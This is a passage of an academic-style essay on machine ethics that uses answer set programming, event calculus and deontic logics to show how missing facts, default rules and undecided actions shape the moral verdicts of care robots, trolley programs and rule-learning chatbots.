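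Their definition of a situation applies the closed-world assumption to facts by treating every perception as false unless it is in the set of true ones. One of the ten perceptions is that the patient has been immobile for a long time. If a sensor fails to detect this, the robot treats it as false and scores its actions accordingly, so the assumption is only as reliable as the sensors.

The decision tree also generalises from examples supplied by the project's ethicist, since it has to produce scores for any of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of ten perceptions. In a new situation, the robot can therefore go wrong through a missed perception, a poor extrapolation of the scores or a presumed preference between actions, but it will still have an action at the top of its list.

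A learned principle may fail to divide three or more actions into ranked groups of equals, although Anderson and Anderson say that a principle's preference relation is transitive and does this. For example, under the single-duty rule with a bound of −1, an action scoring 1 beats one scoring −1, but both tie with an action scoring 0, so no ranking into groups of equals fits all three comparisons. The six-case driving principle has the same defect. Depending on the sorting method, the order in which the robot lists its actions could therefore affect which one it performs.

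Liao and colleagues add a formal system of arguments and counterarguments to the robot so that it can explain why it selected one action and rejected another. They also use the system to identify and handle inconsistent knowledge. The system makes the robot's reasoning easier to inspect, which would help someone find a misleading clause.

The most recent project on the Andersons' website, Machine Ethics, dates from 2022, but others still study where a machine's principles should come from. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* discusses MedEthEx as a predecessor and resolves conflicts between principles by weighing arguments. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a user enters a planning problem and some high-level ethical principles, and a large language model proposes specific rules. The user can edit and prioritise these rules, then review the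 code the model writes from them.

Principles2Plan replaces the search for agreed cases with a review of rules proposed by a model. Users can correct a bad rule more easily than they can notice a missing one. Principles2Plan also displays the plan made with the ethical rules next to one made without them. If both plans contain the same objectionable step, the user may notice that no rule covers it.

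## Exceptions and missing facts in answer set programs

The privacy rule had one exception, the patient's consent, but many moral rules have more. One should tell the truth, unless the listener is planning a murder, or the truth would break a confidence, and so on. With negation as failure, an author can write such a rule without listing every exception in advance:

```
tell_truth(L) ← asks(L), not exception(L).
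exception(L) ← plans_murder(L).
```

The robot tells a listener the truth unless it can derive an exception. If its designers later think of another exception, they can add a line without changing the first rule. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) describes default rules of this kind as a way to "jump to a conclusion in the presence of incomplete knowledge". This is also their weakness, because the robot will tell a murderer the truth if nobody has recorded his plans.

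### Lying to a murderer

*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) uses answer set programming to model a dispute between Immanuel Kant and the political writer Benjamin Constant. Suppose you live in occupied France, you have hidden a friend from the Gestapo, and officers ask where he is. Kant held that we must tell the truth even in a case like this. Constant replied that some moral principles are more general than others and that the most specific one applies, so we should generally tell the truth but don't owe it to someone who doesn't deserve it.

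Read as ordinary logic, Constant's position is inconsistent. *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents* points out that the general rule applies in every situation, including those where the specific rule requires the opposite. Ganascia avoids the contradiction by making the general rule a default. Slightly simplified, his program is

```
principle(tell(L, truth)) ← not undeserving(L).
principle(tell(L, lie)) ← undeserving(L).
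undeserving(L) ← worst_consequence(tell(L, truth), C), worse(C, tell(L, lie)).
```

A listener is undeserving if the worst consequence of telling him the truth is worse than a lie. The program includes the fact that telling the truth leads to murder, so it derives the exception, and every answer set contains the lie. The programmer did not have to list Gestapo officers or other dangerous visitors as exceptions.

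The exception still depends on what someone has written into the program. If the program has no fact connecting the truth with a murder, it can't derive that the officer is undeserving, and the speaker gives his friend away. The same thing happens if the officers would torture the friend instead of killing him. Ganascia's program ranks murder as worse than anything else by default but has no such rule for torture, so it can't derive that torture is worse than a lie, and the general rule about truth applies.

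Ganascia's Kantian program doesn't have this problem, because it ignores consequences for the friend. It checks whether everyone could adopt the speaker's maxim (the rule he acts on), and it treats people as trustworthy unless their maxim lets them lie. If Peter alone lies to save lives, only he is untrustworthy. But if the speaker accepts a rule that lets everyone lie, nobody is trustworthy, so the program rejects the rule and the speaker has to betray his friend. A missing record of a murder can't change that verdict, but Ganascia concedes that many people will disagree with it.

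Designers can also rank the rules explicitly. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) derives obligations from default rules ranked by priority, and the ranking can be fixed or depend on reasons present in the situation. The ranking determines which rule takes precedence when two apply, but a specific rule can take precedence only if the program has the facts that trigger it.

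### Which way a missing fact changes the verdict

In Constant's program a missing fact produces too much honesty. Elsewhere it can produce too many prohibitions or too many permissions, depending on where the "not" stands. Take a rule against harming people without their consent, together with the permissive closing rule:

```
forbidden(A) ← harms(A, P), not consented(P, A).
permitted(A) ← action(A), not forbidden(A).
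```

A care robot can draw blood from a patient called Maria, which hurts her a little. Here is what happens when one true fact is missing from its records:

| What is true | Missing record | Correct verdict | Program's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing blood harms Maria, and she consented | her consent | permitted | forbidden |
| Drawing blood harms Maria, and she did not consent | the harm | forbidden | permitted |

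The robot becomes too cautious if a consent form is lost and too permissive if a record of harm is lost. If the clinic pays for better records, it has a reason to start with records of harm, although wrongly prohibiting the blood test can also be serious if Maria needs it urgently.

One can predict the direction of such errors by counting each "not" in the chain of rules from the missing fact to the verdict. If the number is even, losing the fact can remove the verdict but can't create it, and if the number is odd, the reverse is true.

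To see a longer path, suppose the designers add that a signature doesn't count if the patient was sedated, and let the program derive consent only in this way:

```
consented(P, A) ← signed(P, A), not sedated(P).
```

| Missing fact | Path to "permitted" | Number of "not"s | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| action | permitted | 0 | a permission disappears |
| harms | forbidden, permitted | 1 | a permission appears |
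| signed | consented, forbidden, permitted | 2 | a permission disappears |
| sedated | consented, forbidden, permitted | 3 | a permission appears |

The test works because rules without "not" never yield more conclusions from fewer facts. Each "not" reverses the effect of a missing fact, since losing a conclusion can make its negation succeed. Adding a false fact has the opposite effect from omitting a true one, so a forged signature can create a permission.

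Sometimes a fact reaches the verdict by several paths that disagree. Suppose the program also forbids whatever a patient has refused, but ignores refusals made under sedation:

```
forbidden(A) ← refused(P, A), not sedated(P).
```

Now one path from "sedated" has three "not"s and another has two. Losing the record of Maria's sedation creates a permission if she signed for the blood test while sedated, but removes one if she refused a harmless extra blanket while sedated. Counting the "not"s doesn't settle the effect in general, so the designers have to work through the cases.

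The test also requires that no predicate depend on its own negation, because each predicate must be settled before "not" is applied to it. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, note that a program with no constraints and no such cycles is in effect an ordinary Prolog program. Ganascia's model of Aristotelian ethics does have a cycle, since an action can be just if it is not shown to be unjust and unjust if it is not shown to be just. When the program ranks lying as worse than murder and murder as worse than lying, the agent should tell the truth in half of the answer sets and lie in the other half. Adding the fact that lying is better than murder eliminates the answer sets in which the agent should tell the truth. Without that fact, the program has two incompatible recommendations, so there is no single verdict whose direction one could predict.

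### Conditions that continue until something ends them

So far the facts have had no dates, but consent can be withdrawn and people can walk off railway tracks. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a way of writing logic programs about change. It describes the world by fluents, which are properties that can be true at one time and false at another. Its central rules are roughly

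```
holds(F, T+1) ← initiates(E, F, T).
holds(F, T+1) ← holds(F, T), not clipped(F, T).
clipped(F, T) ← terminates(E, F, T).
```

When an event makes a fluent true, the fluent stays true until the program derives that some event has ended it, so nobody has to record at every moment that a bridge is still standing. But if the event that ended a fluent was never recorded, the program still treats the fluent as true.

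Berreby and colleagues used a version of the event calculus in their 2015 trolley program. They wanted to keep the moral rules in a separate layer from the description of the world. The train moves one section of track at a time. Five people stand on the fourth section of the main track, one person stands on the third section of the side track, and an onlooker stands on a bridge. The agent can throw the switch or push the onlooker onto the track. Everything after that, including any crash, happens automatically once its preconditions hold.

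The moral layer starts from a list of rights, such as the right to stay alive, and counts an event as undesirable if it ends one of them. An action is impermissible if an undesirable event serves as a means to something good, which includes preventing another undesirable event. As in QUALM, the program derives which harms are means, so it rejects pushing the onlooker and allows throwing the switch. It also correctly handles the case of an empty side track, which the 2009 Bystander program got wrong. The train keeps running, and the agent may divert it.

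Suppose that the five go to lunch as the train sets off, and that the program has no event for leaving the track. The persistence rule then implies that they are still there when the train would arrive. The program therefore derives that throwing the switch prevents a crash that would kill five, compares this with one death, and permits the agent to kill the person on the side track, even though this saves no one.

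Adding the missing event does not correct the verdict. With the departure in the program, throwing the switch no longer prevents any deaths. Double effect is a test for actions with both good and bad effects, and throwing the switch now has only a bad one, so the rule that compares the two never applies. The action also passes the condition on its nature, because moving a switch ends nobody's rights. The last step discards only actions that the program has shown to be impermissible, so it again keeps throwing the switch.

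*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) lists a separate rule against purely harmful actions among those that Berreby's group formalised in 2017. In the lunch break case, the program would forbid throwing the switch if it had both this rule and the missing event, but adding only one of them would not correct its answer.

In Berreby and colleagues' moral layer, another default classes an event as indifferent if the program can't prove it desirable or undesirable. If staying alive is the only right on the list, torturing the railway guard is indifferent, and the agent may do it to stop the train. Adding a right not to be tortured would make it undesirable and hence impermissible. Using a list of rights improves on the earlier label "intentional killing" because the same moral rules work for any right, but someone still has to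 add each right.

Persistence can also make the robot in the blood test too permissive when a withdrawal of consent is missing from its records, although a missing consent form makes it too cautious. Suppose Maria signs a consent form on Monday and tells the night nurse on Wednesday that she has changed her mind, but the nurse forgets to record it. If consent is a fluent, it persists to Thursday, and the program concludes that the robot may draw her blood. The path from her withdrawal to "permitted" has three "not"s: the withdrawal ends the consent, the consent blocks the prohibition, and the prohibition blocks the permission.

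Berreby and colleagues exempt some fluents from persistence, such as the train's position, which lasts for only one step. A clinic could treat consent the same way and have the robot obtain it again before each procedure. A lost record would then lead to a prohibition, but the robot would have to ask Maria the same question every morning.

### Causes of harm in a fully described world

Moral verdicts often depend on who caused a harm, and causes can overlap. In an example from Sarmiento and colleagues, a speaker factory and a medicine factory beside a lake start production at the same moment. The waste water from either one alone would make the lake too polluted for the local treatment plant, leaving a village without drinking water. Lawyers often count an act as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test neither factory caused the shortage, since the other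 would have caused it anyway.

Sarmiento and colleagues instead use a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. Each factory is a necessary part of such a set, so both are causes. If the speaker factory had started hours earlier and polluted the lake first, it alone would be the cause. Their main addition to earlier work is a translation of this definition into answer set programming, and they prove the translation sound and complete. It allows an ethics program to handle simultaneous events and harms with more than one sufficient cause.

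"Complete" here means that the program finds every cause that fits the definition in the world as described, but the description may omit relevant facts. Waste from the medicine factory reaches the lake untreated only because that factory's treatment plant has broken down. In the model every fluent has to be true or false at each moment, so the program must start with the plant either broken or working. A modeller who assumes that unreported faults don't exist would start with a working plant, and the program would identify only the speaker factory as a cause.

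Fluents also persist in this model. Sarmiento and colleagues mention a variation on the trolley problem in which a hitman shoots one of the people before the train is diverted. A program that compares only the beginning with the end would wrongly attribute that death to the person at the switch. Their definition avoids this mistake because an event's effect counts only if it changes something, and the man is already dead when the train hits him. But if nobody has modelled the shot, he stays alive in the program until the train hits him, and the program attributes his death to the person at the switch.

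### Learned rules for customer service

In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (2019), Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and Francesca Lisi used inductive logic programming to have a computer learn detailed rules from cases for judging messages to customers against a company's code of ethics. They did this because such codes demand honesty or accountability without explaining what these require in a particular conversation, and no expert can write a rule for every conversation in advance.

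In their main example a customer asks about a product, and an employee praises it as environmentally friendly, which has nothing to do with the question. The program received this answer and two others like it as examples of unethical answers. It also received two acceptable answers, which were relevant and contained no such slogan. In 1.7 seconds it learned

```
unethical(V) ← sensitive_slogan(V), not_relevant(V), answer(V).
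```

That rule is reasonable, but either of its first two conditions alone would have separated the five examples. The examples therefore don't show that an answer must be both irrelevant and a sensitive slogan to be unethical.

The background program also contains the rule

```
not_relevant(X) ← not relevant(X), answer(X).
```

so an answer counts as irrelevant unless someone has recorded that it is relevant. Counting from the facts to "unethical" gives one "not" for relevance and none for the slogan. If a trainer forgets to record that a slogan is relevant, the program can wrongly condemn it. If the trainer forgets to record that an answer is a slogan, the program can wrongly clear it. An employee's insult that nobody has labelled is irrelevant by default, but the program can't derive that it is a slogan, so the rule doesn't apply.

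Dyoub and colleagues added cases about passing one client's information to another and about criticizing a competitor. In the competitor case, the employee says truthfully that another company uses substandard materials, and the trainer marks this as unethical. The resulting rule classifies giving negative information about any competitor as unethical when a customer has asked about it. The rule would even apply to warning a customer that a competitor's heaters have been catching fire, because no training case contained a justified warning from which the program could have learned an exception.

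The same researchers applied the approach to a chatbot. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, used a method that revises its rules as each example arrives:

| Example | Trainer's verdict | When an answer is unethical, after this example |
|---|---|---|
| A product is a healthy way to lose weight, marked as lacking evidence | unethical | always |
| A claim marked as having evidence | not unethical | if marked as lacking evidence |
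| "Without our product you become fat", marked as exploiting emotions and spreading a false belief | unethical | no change |
| A message that exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | not unethical | if marked as lacking evidence or as spreading a false belief |
| A message that does neither | not unethical | no change |

A sixth example, another message that exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, already falls under these rules.

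After the first example, the program would have classified "Good morning" as unethical. One counterexample reversed the default, so that an answer is acceptable unless it carries a particular label. The third row is also odd because the trainer has just marked a message as unethical, but the rules don't cover it until after the fourth example.

The chatbot is supposed to avoid answers that its rules class as unethical, so any other answer can go out to the customer. The learner could choose only among three labels that its designers had picked beforehand, and none of them concerns rudeness, so an insulting reply gets through. GenEth, by contrast, prompted its user to add a duty when two cases conflicted. A message that frightens customers with true statements also gets through. Dyoub and colleagues write that deliberately using fear to manipulate customers is unethical, but their fourth example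 taught the program that exploiting emotions is acceptable when no false belief is involved. They describe the experiment as preliminary and leave a test in real conversations to future work.

A health claim that nobody has checked also reaches the customer. In this program "lacking evidence" is a label that the trainer has to enter, so a missing label counts in the claim's favour. One more line would reverse that:

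```
lacks_evidence(X) ← answer(X), not has_evidence(X).
```

The program would then block every unchecked health claim, but it would also block "Good morning", because nobody records evidence for greetings. The designers could restrict the line to answers labelled as health claims. That would let greetings through again, but also any health claim that the trainer had forgotten to label.

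## Representing an action whose moral status is undecided

The chatbot's rules divided answers into unethical ones and all the rest, so a health claim that nobody had checked passed as acceptable. A program can instead keep a third class for actions that its authors never settled. There are several ways to do this, and they don't all give the same result for the care robot's hidden pill. This is the privacy code again, with a list of actions and the rule that clears disclosures made with consent:

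```
action(tell_daughter).  action(tell_employer).  action(hide_pill).
discloses(tell_daughter).  discloses(tell_employer).
consented(tell_daughter).
forbidden(X) ← discloses(X), not consented(X).
-forbidden(X) ← discloses(X), consented(X).
```

### Deriving neither answer

If the designers read `-forbidden` as "permitted", one more rule gives a name to whatever is left over:

```
undecided(A) ← action(A), not forbidden(A), not -forbidden(A).
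```

The only answer set now contains `forbidden(tell_employer)`, `-forbidden(tell_daughter)` and `undecided(hide_pill)`. The rule that derives `undecided(hide_pill)` has the same form as Gelfond and Lifschitz's rule for sending students to interview. If someone later adds a rule against deception and records that hiding the pill is deceptive, the program derives `forbidden(hide_pill)` and no longer derives `undecided(hide_pill)`.

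A programmer can easily lose the `undecided` label by accident. If hiding pills isn't listed as an action, the query `undecided(hide_pill)` fails, just as it does for an action whose status is decided. If the program still contains the permissive closed-world rule, `-forbidden(X) ← not forbidden(X)`, no action can be undecided.

An action can also be labeled undecided because a fact is missing. Suppose the designers replace `not consented(X)` with `-consented(X)` in the privacy rule, so that the rule requires proof that consent was not given. Telling the patient's sister, whose consent form is missing, then becomes undecided. It gets the same label as the pill, which is undecided because no norm covers it.

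Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, shows how to distinguish some of these causes. Her framework applies to policies written in AOPL, a language that Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed in 2008 for stating what an autonomous agent may and must do. AOPL has separate rules for "permitted" and its explicit negation. An action is strongly compliant if the policy entails that it is permitted, and weakly compliant if the policy doesn't entail that it is not permitted. Hiding the pill would be weakly but not strongly compliant.

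Inclezan calls an action underspecified in a state if the policy contains no explicit information about whether it is permitted. Her framework checks whether the policy has rules about the action and, if so, explains why they don't apply. Since no facts are unknown in an AOPL state, an underspecified action always lacks an applicable norm.

Her example is a military policy under which officers may not command missions they authorised, but colonels may. Neither rule applies to a captain who did not authorise a mission, so whether he may command it is underspecified. Whoever wrote the policy presumably assumed that he may. Another rule obliges an officer to command a mission if a superior orders it, so if the captain receives such an order, the program can derive that he must command the mission without deriving that he may.

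The rule for "undecided" misses one kind of open case altogether. Suppose an ethics board decides that deceiving a patient is normally forbidden and that giving prescribed medicine is normally permitted, but doesn't rank the two. In AOPL's translation into answer set programming, each default applies unless the program derives the opposite:

```
forbidden(X) ← deceives(X), not -forbidden(X).
-forbidden(X) ← gives_medicine(X), not forbidden(X).
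```

Hiding the pill does both, so the program has two answer sets, one with each verdict. Neither contains `undecided(hide_pill)`, because each contains a verdict. Inclezan calls such a policy ambiguous and tests for ambiguity separately.

### A third truth value

The well-founded semantics looks like a natural home for undecided actions. Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf, who set it out in *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs*, give every program a single model in which an atom can be true, false or undefined. The computer starts with every atom undefined and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

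1. Make an atom true if all the conditions of one of its rules are true.
2. Make a group of atoms false if every rule for them has a condition that is already false or needs another atom in the group to be true first.

An atom with no rules forms such a group by itself, so it becomes false. Baumgartner, in *The Well-Founded Model*, illustrates this with a game in which a position is winning if the player can move from it to a position that is not winning:

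```
win(X) ← move(X,Y), not win(Y).
move(c,d).  move(a,b).  move(b,a).
```

Position d has no moves, so `win(d)` is false, which makes `win(c)` true. Positions a and b each win only if the other doesn't, so both remain undefined.

Hiding the pill is like position d. The code has no fact or rule that implies `discloses(hide_pill)`, so that atom is false, and so is `forbidden(hide_pill)`. If the computer treats `-forbidden(hide_pill)` as a separate atom, that is also false. The third value never appears because it is for circular dependence through "not", and the problem here is a missing rule.

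Designers could create a circle on purpose. They would replace the `-forbidden` rule with an explicit permission and add both of the closing rules discussed earlier:

```
permitted(X) ← discloses(X), consented(X).
permitted(A) ← action(A), not forbidden(A).
forbidden(A) ← action(A), not permitted(A).
```

Telling the employer is still forbidden and telling the daughter is permitted, but for the pill "forbidden" and "permitted" both become undefined.

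| Rules about hiding the pill | Well-founded value of `forbidden(hide_pill)` | Stable models |
|---|---|---|
| none that applies | false | one, without the atom |
| forbidden if a similar action is forbidden, and vice versa | false | one, without the atom |
| both closing rules | undefined | two, one with the atom and one without |

This marks the gap correctly, but the closing rules produce the mark. "Undefined" can also result when no norm is missing, as with a pair of rules to alert the doctor if the nurse is not alerted, and to alert the nurse if the doctor is not. So an auditor who sees the value still has to check the rules that produced it.

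### Declaring some lists complete

In *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (1997), Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld describe software agents that have incomplete information about a computer network. Such an agent can't assume that it has a record of every file, but once it has listed a directory, it has a record of every file in that directory. The agent can store this as a local closed-world statement. The statement LCW(Φ) means that the agent has enough information to determine whether each instance of Φ is true or false. When the agent has no record of a fact, it answers "false" if a local closed-world statement covers the fact and "unknown" otherwise.

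The designers of the care robot could write two statements of this kind as rules:

```
-consented(X) ← discloses(X), not consented(X).   % the clinic files every form
-forbidden(X) ← discloses(X), not forbidden(X).   % the board has reviewed all disclosures
```

Kowalski's proposal was to declare whole predicates complete. The second line here closes "forbidden" for disclosures and leaves it open for everything else. If these statements replace the rule that clears disclosures made with consent, the results depend on what the designers declare complete:

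| Declared complete | tell_employer | tell_daughter | hide_pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| consent records | forbidden | undecided | undecided |
| consent records and prohibitions on disclosures | forbidden | permitted | undecided |
| consent records and all prohibitions | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

The middle row seems the most useful to me. An ethics board that has spent a year on confidentiality can reasonably claim to have found the prohibitions in that area, without also claiming to have considered whether to put medicine in yoghurt.

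The claim can go out of date. Suppose the robot gets a camera and the patient agrees to let her daughter watch a video stream of the room. The stream is a disclosure with consent, so the second line clears it, even though the board never considered the visitors who appear in the video. Etzioni and his colleagues have their agent withdraw a completeness statement when an action may have made it false, for instance by adding a file to a directory. Nothing in the robot's program connects a new camera with the board's review, so a person would have to withdraw the statement.

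### Trying both answers

A program can also work out what would follow from each possible answer to an undecided question. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023), in *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)*, do this for the rules that schools in the Madrid region use to award secondary-school places. Their system runs on s(CASP), an implementation of answer set programming that starts from a query and explores only the rules relevant to it.

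Living in the school's district counts in an applicant's favour, and an applicant from another district can qualify in a case of *force majeure*. The regulations don't define such cases in advance, so the program contains

```
force_majeure ← not n_force_majeure.
n_force_majeure ← not force_majeure.
```

which produces one model with *force majeure* and one without. Student 3 comes from a large family but lives outside the district and has no sibling at the school. The program finds a model in which this student gets a place, and its printed explanation includes the line "it is assumed that 'force_majeure' holds". If the query excludes that assumption, the program finds no model.

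The same pattern works for the pill, starting again from the code at the beginning of this section:

```
forbidden(A) ← action(A), not -forbidden(A).
-forbidden(A) ← action(A), not forbidden(A).
```

The verdicts for the employer and the daughter stay the same, because the code already derives them. Hiding the pill is forbidden in one answer set and permitted in the other. The atom `undecided(hide_pill)` appears in neither, so a designer has to compare answer sets to recognise an undecided action. Ten independent undecided actions would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answer sets, although a query about the pill needn't explore the other nine actions.

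With one answer set for each possible verdict, the program can reason by cases. Suppose the home's procedures require the robot to report a missed dose to the nurse if hiding the pill is forbidden, and to report a hidden dose to her if it is permitted. Both answer sets then contain a report to the nurse. With explicit negation alone, the program derives neither verdict and therefore no report. Arias and colleagues suggest collecting the models to see what holds in all of them and which missing information would change a decision.

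A user who looks at a single model can easily mistake an assumption for a finding. In the summary of results, students 1, 3, 4 and 5 all have "yes" for a school place, but only student 1 gets one without an assumption. Student 4 hasn't shown that the family receives an income benefit or that the student has the required English certificate. The program finds a model in which this student gets a place and, if the user asks for it, one in which the student doesn't. Similarly, the program answers yes whether the user queries if hiding the pill is permitted or if it is forbidden.

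Arias and colleagues use alternatives for several kinds of open question. An official could check the facts about Student 4's documents, but somebody has to interpret the concept of *force majeure*. Student 5, a foreign student, gets a place if the school exercises its discretion to favour such applicants, and the law allows either choice. The answer sets alone don't show which kind of question is open.

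The program treats a school's own criterion as lawful unless it can derive that the criterion is unlawful. A school may add a criterion CC if `purpose(CC), not unlawful(CC)` holds. Student 6 would benefit from a criterion favouring an ethnic group, but gets no place because the program contains the fact that this criterion discriminates by race. If somebody deleted that fact, the program would find a model with a place for student 6. Arias and colleagues also write that schools may not award points for a high IQ, but the program's only grounds for unlawfulness are discrimination by sex, race or religion. Only the purpose condition excludes an IQ criterion, and the program would allow one if somebody recorded that it promotes diversity.

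### Computing weak and strong permission separately

Defeasible logic is a rule-based formalism in which a rule's conclusion holds unless a contrary rule blocks it. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, give it separate rules for obligations and permissions. For each action, the computer tries to prove an obligation and a permission, and it records failures as well as successes. With h for "the robot hides the pill", O for "obligatory" and P for "permitted", the relevant results are:

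- +∂ₚ h: the computer has proved the permission Ph, so h is strongly permitted.
- −∂ₒ ¬h: the computer has established that it can't prove O¬h, an obligation not to hide the pill, so h is weakly permitted.

Governatori and colleagues prove that if there are no rules of a given kind for an action, and no moral conclusions among the initial facts, any attempt to derive a conclusion of that kind about the action fails. A code with no rule about the pill therefore yields −∂ₒ ¬h and −∂ₚ h, which makes hiding it weakly but not strongly permitted. The same is true of leaving the pill alone.

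The two permissions also differ in whether they can satisfy the condition of another rule. Suppose the code allows the robot to hide the patient's vitamins if it is permitted to hide her pill. A weak permission does not supply Ph, the rule's condition, so the rule doesn't apply. In the answer set program with a permissive closing rule, it would apply, and one unexamined permission would lead to another. Governatori and colleagues mention that one could change the logic so that a weak permission is enough, which would remove this protection.

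In this logic a strong permission implies a weak one. This holds even for the contradictory codes that worried Ratti and Rodríguez, because a permissive rule has to overcome every applicable prohibition before the computer derives the permission. The computation is also fast, and its running time is proportional to the size of the code.

However, conflicting norms can produce the same pair of results as a gap, such as the code's lack of any norm about the pill. In another of their examples, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency, with no ranking between the two. The computer can prove neither obligation for an ambulance, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted and neither is strongly permitted.

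### Deontic operators in answer set programming

So far "forbidden" has been an ordinary predicate, whose name has no effect on how the program reasons. Some researchers add dedicated deontic operators for obligation, prohibition and permission, which obey their own rules. In *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit Negation*, Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre (2023) define such a logic, called DELX, and show that its theories can be translated into answer set programs. Cabalar and Manteiga Moar (2024) built a solver, Deolingo, for it.

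*Deontic ASP* (Cabalar 2022) explains how the two negations combine with F, for "forbidden". In the notation used here, `-F p` is an explicit permission for p and `not F p` is an implicit one. Hiding the pill and not hiding it are both only implicitly permitted. The notation keeps the two kinds of permission distinct, but the name "implicit permission" is a little unfortunate, because a designer who counts implicit permissions as permissions has adopted a permissive closing rule without writing one.

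*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines DELX with a version of answer set programming for reasoning about time. Because the combination keeps explicit negation, a code should be able to leave the moral status of hiding the pill undecided on Monday and settle it on Tuesday.

AOPL is also still in use. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) keeps AOPL's separate rules for "permitted" and "not permitted", so if a policy has no rule about the pill, the program derives neither. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) is about agents that reason about penalties. If no rule covers hiding pills, a penalty for breaking rules can't discourage the robot from hiding them.

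In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gopal Gupta and colleagues represent norms as integrity constraints for s(CASP) to resolve puzzles such as Chisholm's paradox. In the paradox, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, and he doesn't go. Standard deontic logic derives both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to. Gupta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by switching off the constraint that he must go once the program contains the fact that he doesn't.

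Writing the obligation as `go ← not -go` would make the program conclude that Jones went whenever it had no information either way. A constraint avoids this because it only checks a possible world (a candidate answer set) and never adds a conclusion to it.

To see how they treat the pill, let the program assume freely that the robot hides it (`hide`), that it doesn't (`-hide`), or neither. The norm then determines which worlds remain. The last row applies their method to a code with no norm about the pill:

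| Norm about hiding the pill | Constraint | Worlds that remain |
|---|---|---|
| obligatory | `← not hide` | {hide} |
| forbidden | `← not -hide` | {-hide} |
| permitted | `← -hide` | {hide} and {} |
| none | none | {hide}, {-hide} and {} |

If no norm covers the action, nothing excludes the world in which the robot hides the pill, so the program in effect permits it. The program also has no atom for the action's moral status, so it can't derive that the status is undecided. A designer would have to notice that the constraint is missing.

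Under the row for "permitted", if the board explicitly permits hiding the pill and the robot's log then records `-hide`, the constraint leaves no answer set. Unless the designers add a condition that switches the constraint off, the program treats an unused permission as a violation. This makes an explicit permission more restrictive than having no norm, which can't be what a board means by "you may".

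Two recent logics outside answer set programming leave an action's moral status undecided more directly. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), an explicit conditional prohibition makes an action forbidden when its condition holds, but an action can also be forbidden without one. If there is no explicit norm about the pill, the logic therefore allows both models in which the act is forbidden and models in which it is not, much as under the open-world assumption. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) has one system of rules for obligations and another for permissions, so an action can be covered by neither.

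### Features that have no predicate

All these methods depend on the vocabulary of the code. Suppose the ethics board adds a sensible rule that the robot may feed the patient, and someone records that hiding the pill counts as feeding her, since the pill goes into her yoghurt:

```
feeds(hide_pill).
-forbidden(X) ← feeds(X).
```

The program now derives `-forbidden(hide_pill)`. The rule for "undecided" no longer applies, and the permission is true under the well-founded semantics. A local closed-world statement about disclosures makes no difference, and the two rules that generated both answers now produce only the answer set with the permission. If the board's rule were written as a permissive rule in Governatori and colleagues' logic, hiding the pill would be strongly permitted.

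The trouble is that the code has no predicate for deception, which makes this an axiological gap in Alchourrón and Bulygin's sense. If the designers had the predicate, they could write the rule more cautiously:

```
-forbidden(X) ← feeds(X), -deceives(X).
```

Hiding the pill would then be undecided until the board also added a rule about deception. Nobody could truthfully record that hiding it doesn't deceive the patient. But to write the condition `-deceives(X)`, the designers must already have realized that feeding someone can deceive her.

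## What an agent does when it can derive no verdict

When a program derives `undecided(hide_pill)`, it has no verdict on hiding the tablet in the yoghurt, but the robot must still choose what to do. It can leave the tablet alone and ask somebody in the morning. In other cases, there is no time to wait for an answer.

Suppose Ruth, who lives in a care home, has a severe allergic reaction one night and can hardly breathe. An injection of adrenaline would probably save her. She has no injector, but her neighbour Ines keeps a prescribed one in a bedside drawer. The code contains no norm about treating one resident with another's medicine. The night nurse is fifteen minutes away, doesn't always hear her phone, and may arrive too late. The robot has two actions, `inject` and `wait`, and both are undecided.

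### Suspending and asking

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible" in a logic chosen by humans. If automated reasoning yields no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour while human overseers work out whether the action is permissible, forbidden or obligatory. ACORDA's oracles allow a similar consultation but do not require the agent to stop.

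The overseers use a theorem prover, which looks for a proof, and a model finder, which looks for a situation where the code holds and the conclusion is false. If the prover has found nothing, it may just need more time, but a counterexample from the model finder establishes that there is no proof.

The paper's example is an intensive care unit with two robots. Robot 1 could end a patient's life support so that five other people get her organs. Robot 2 could delay another patient's expensive pain medicine to save money. For each of four candidate codes, the prover tries to derive the best outcome, in which life support continues and the medicine arrives on time:

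| Code | What it requires | Can the prover derive the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| J | robot 1 ends life support | no |
| O | robot 2 does not delay the medicine | no |
| J* | J, and robot 2 delays the medicine | no |
| O* | O, and robot 1 keeps life support on | yes |

J and O get the same answer for different reasons. J requires the killing, which rules out the best outcome, while O contains nothing about life support and so leaves the outcome open. Treating both as failures makes sense here because the overseers are choosing a code in advance and can insist on one that guarantees what they want. Bringsjord and colleagues also expect a real code to be normatively complete, classifying every action within a hospital robot's reach.

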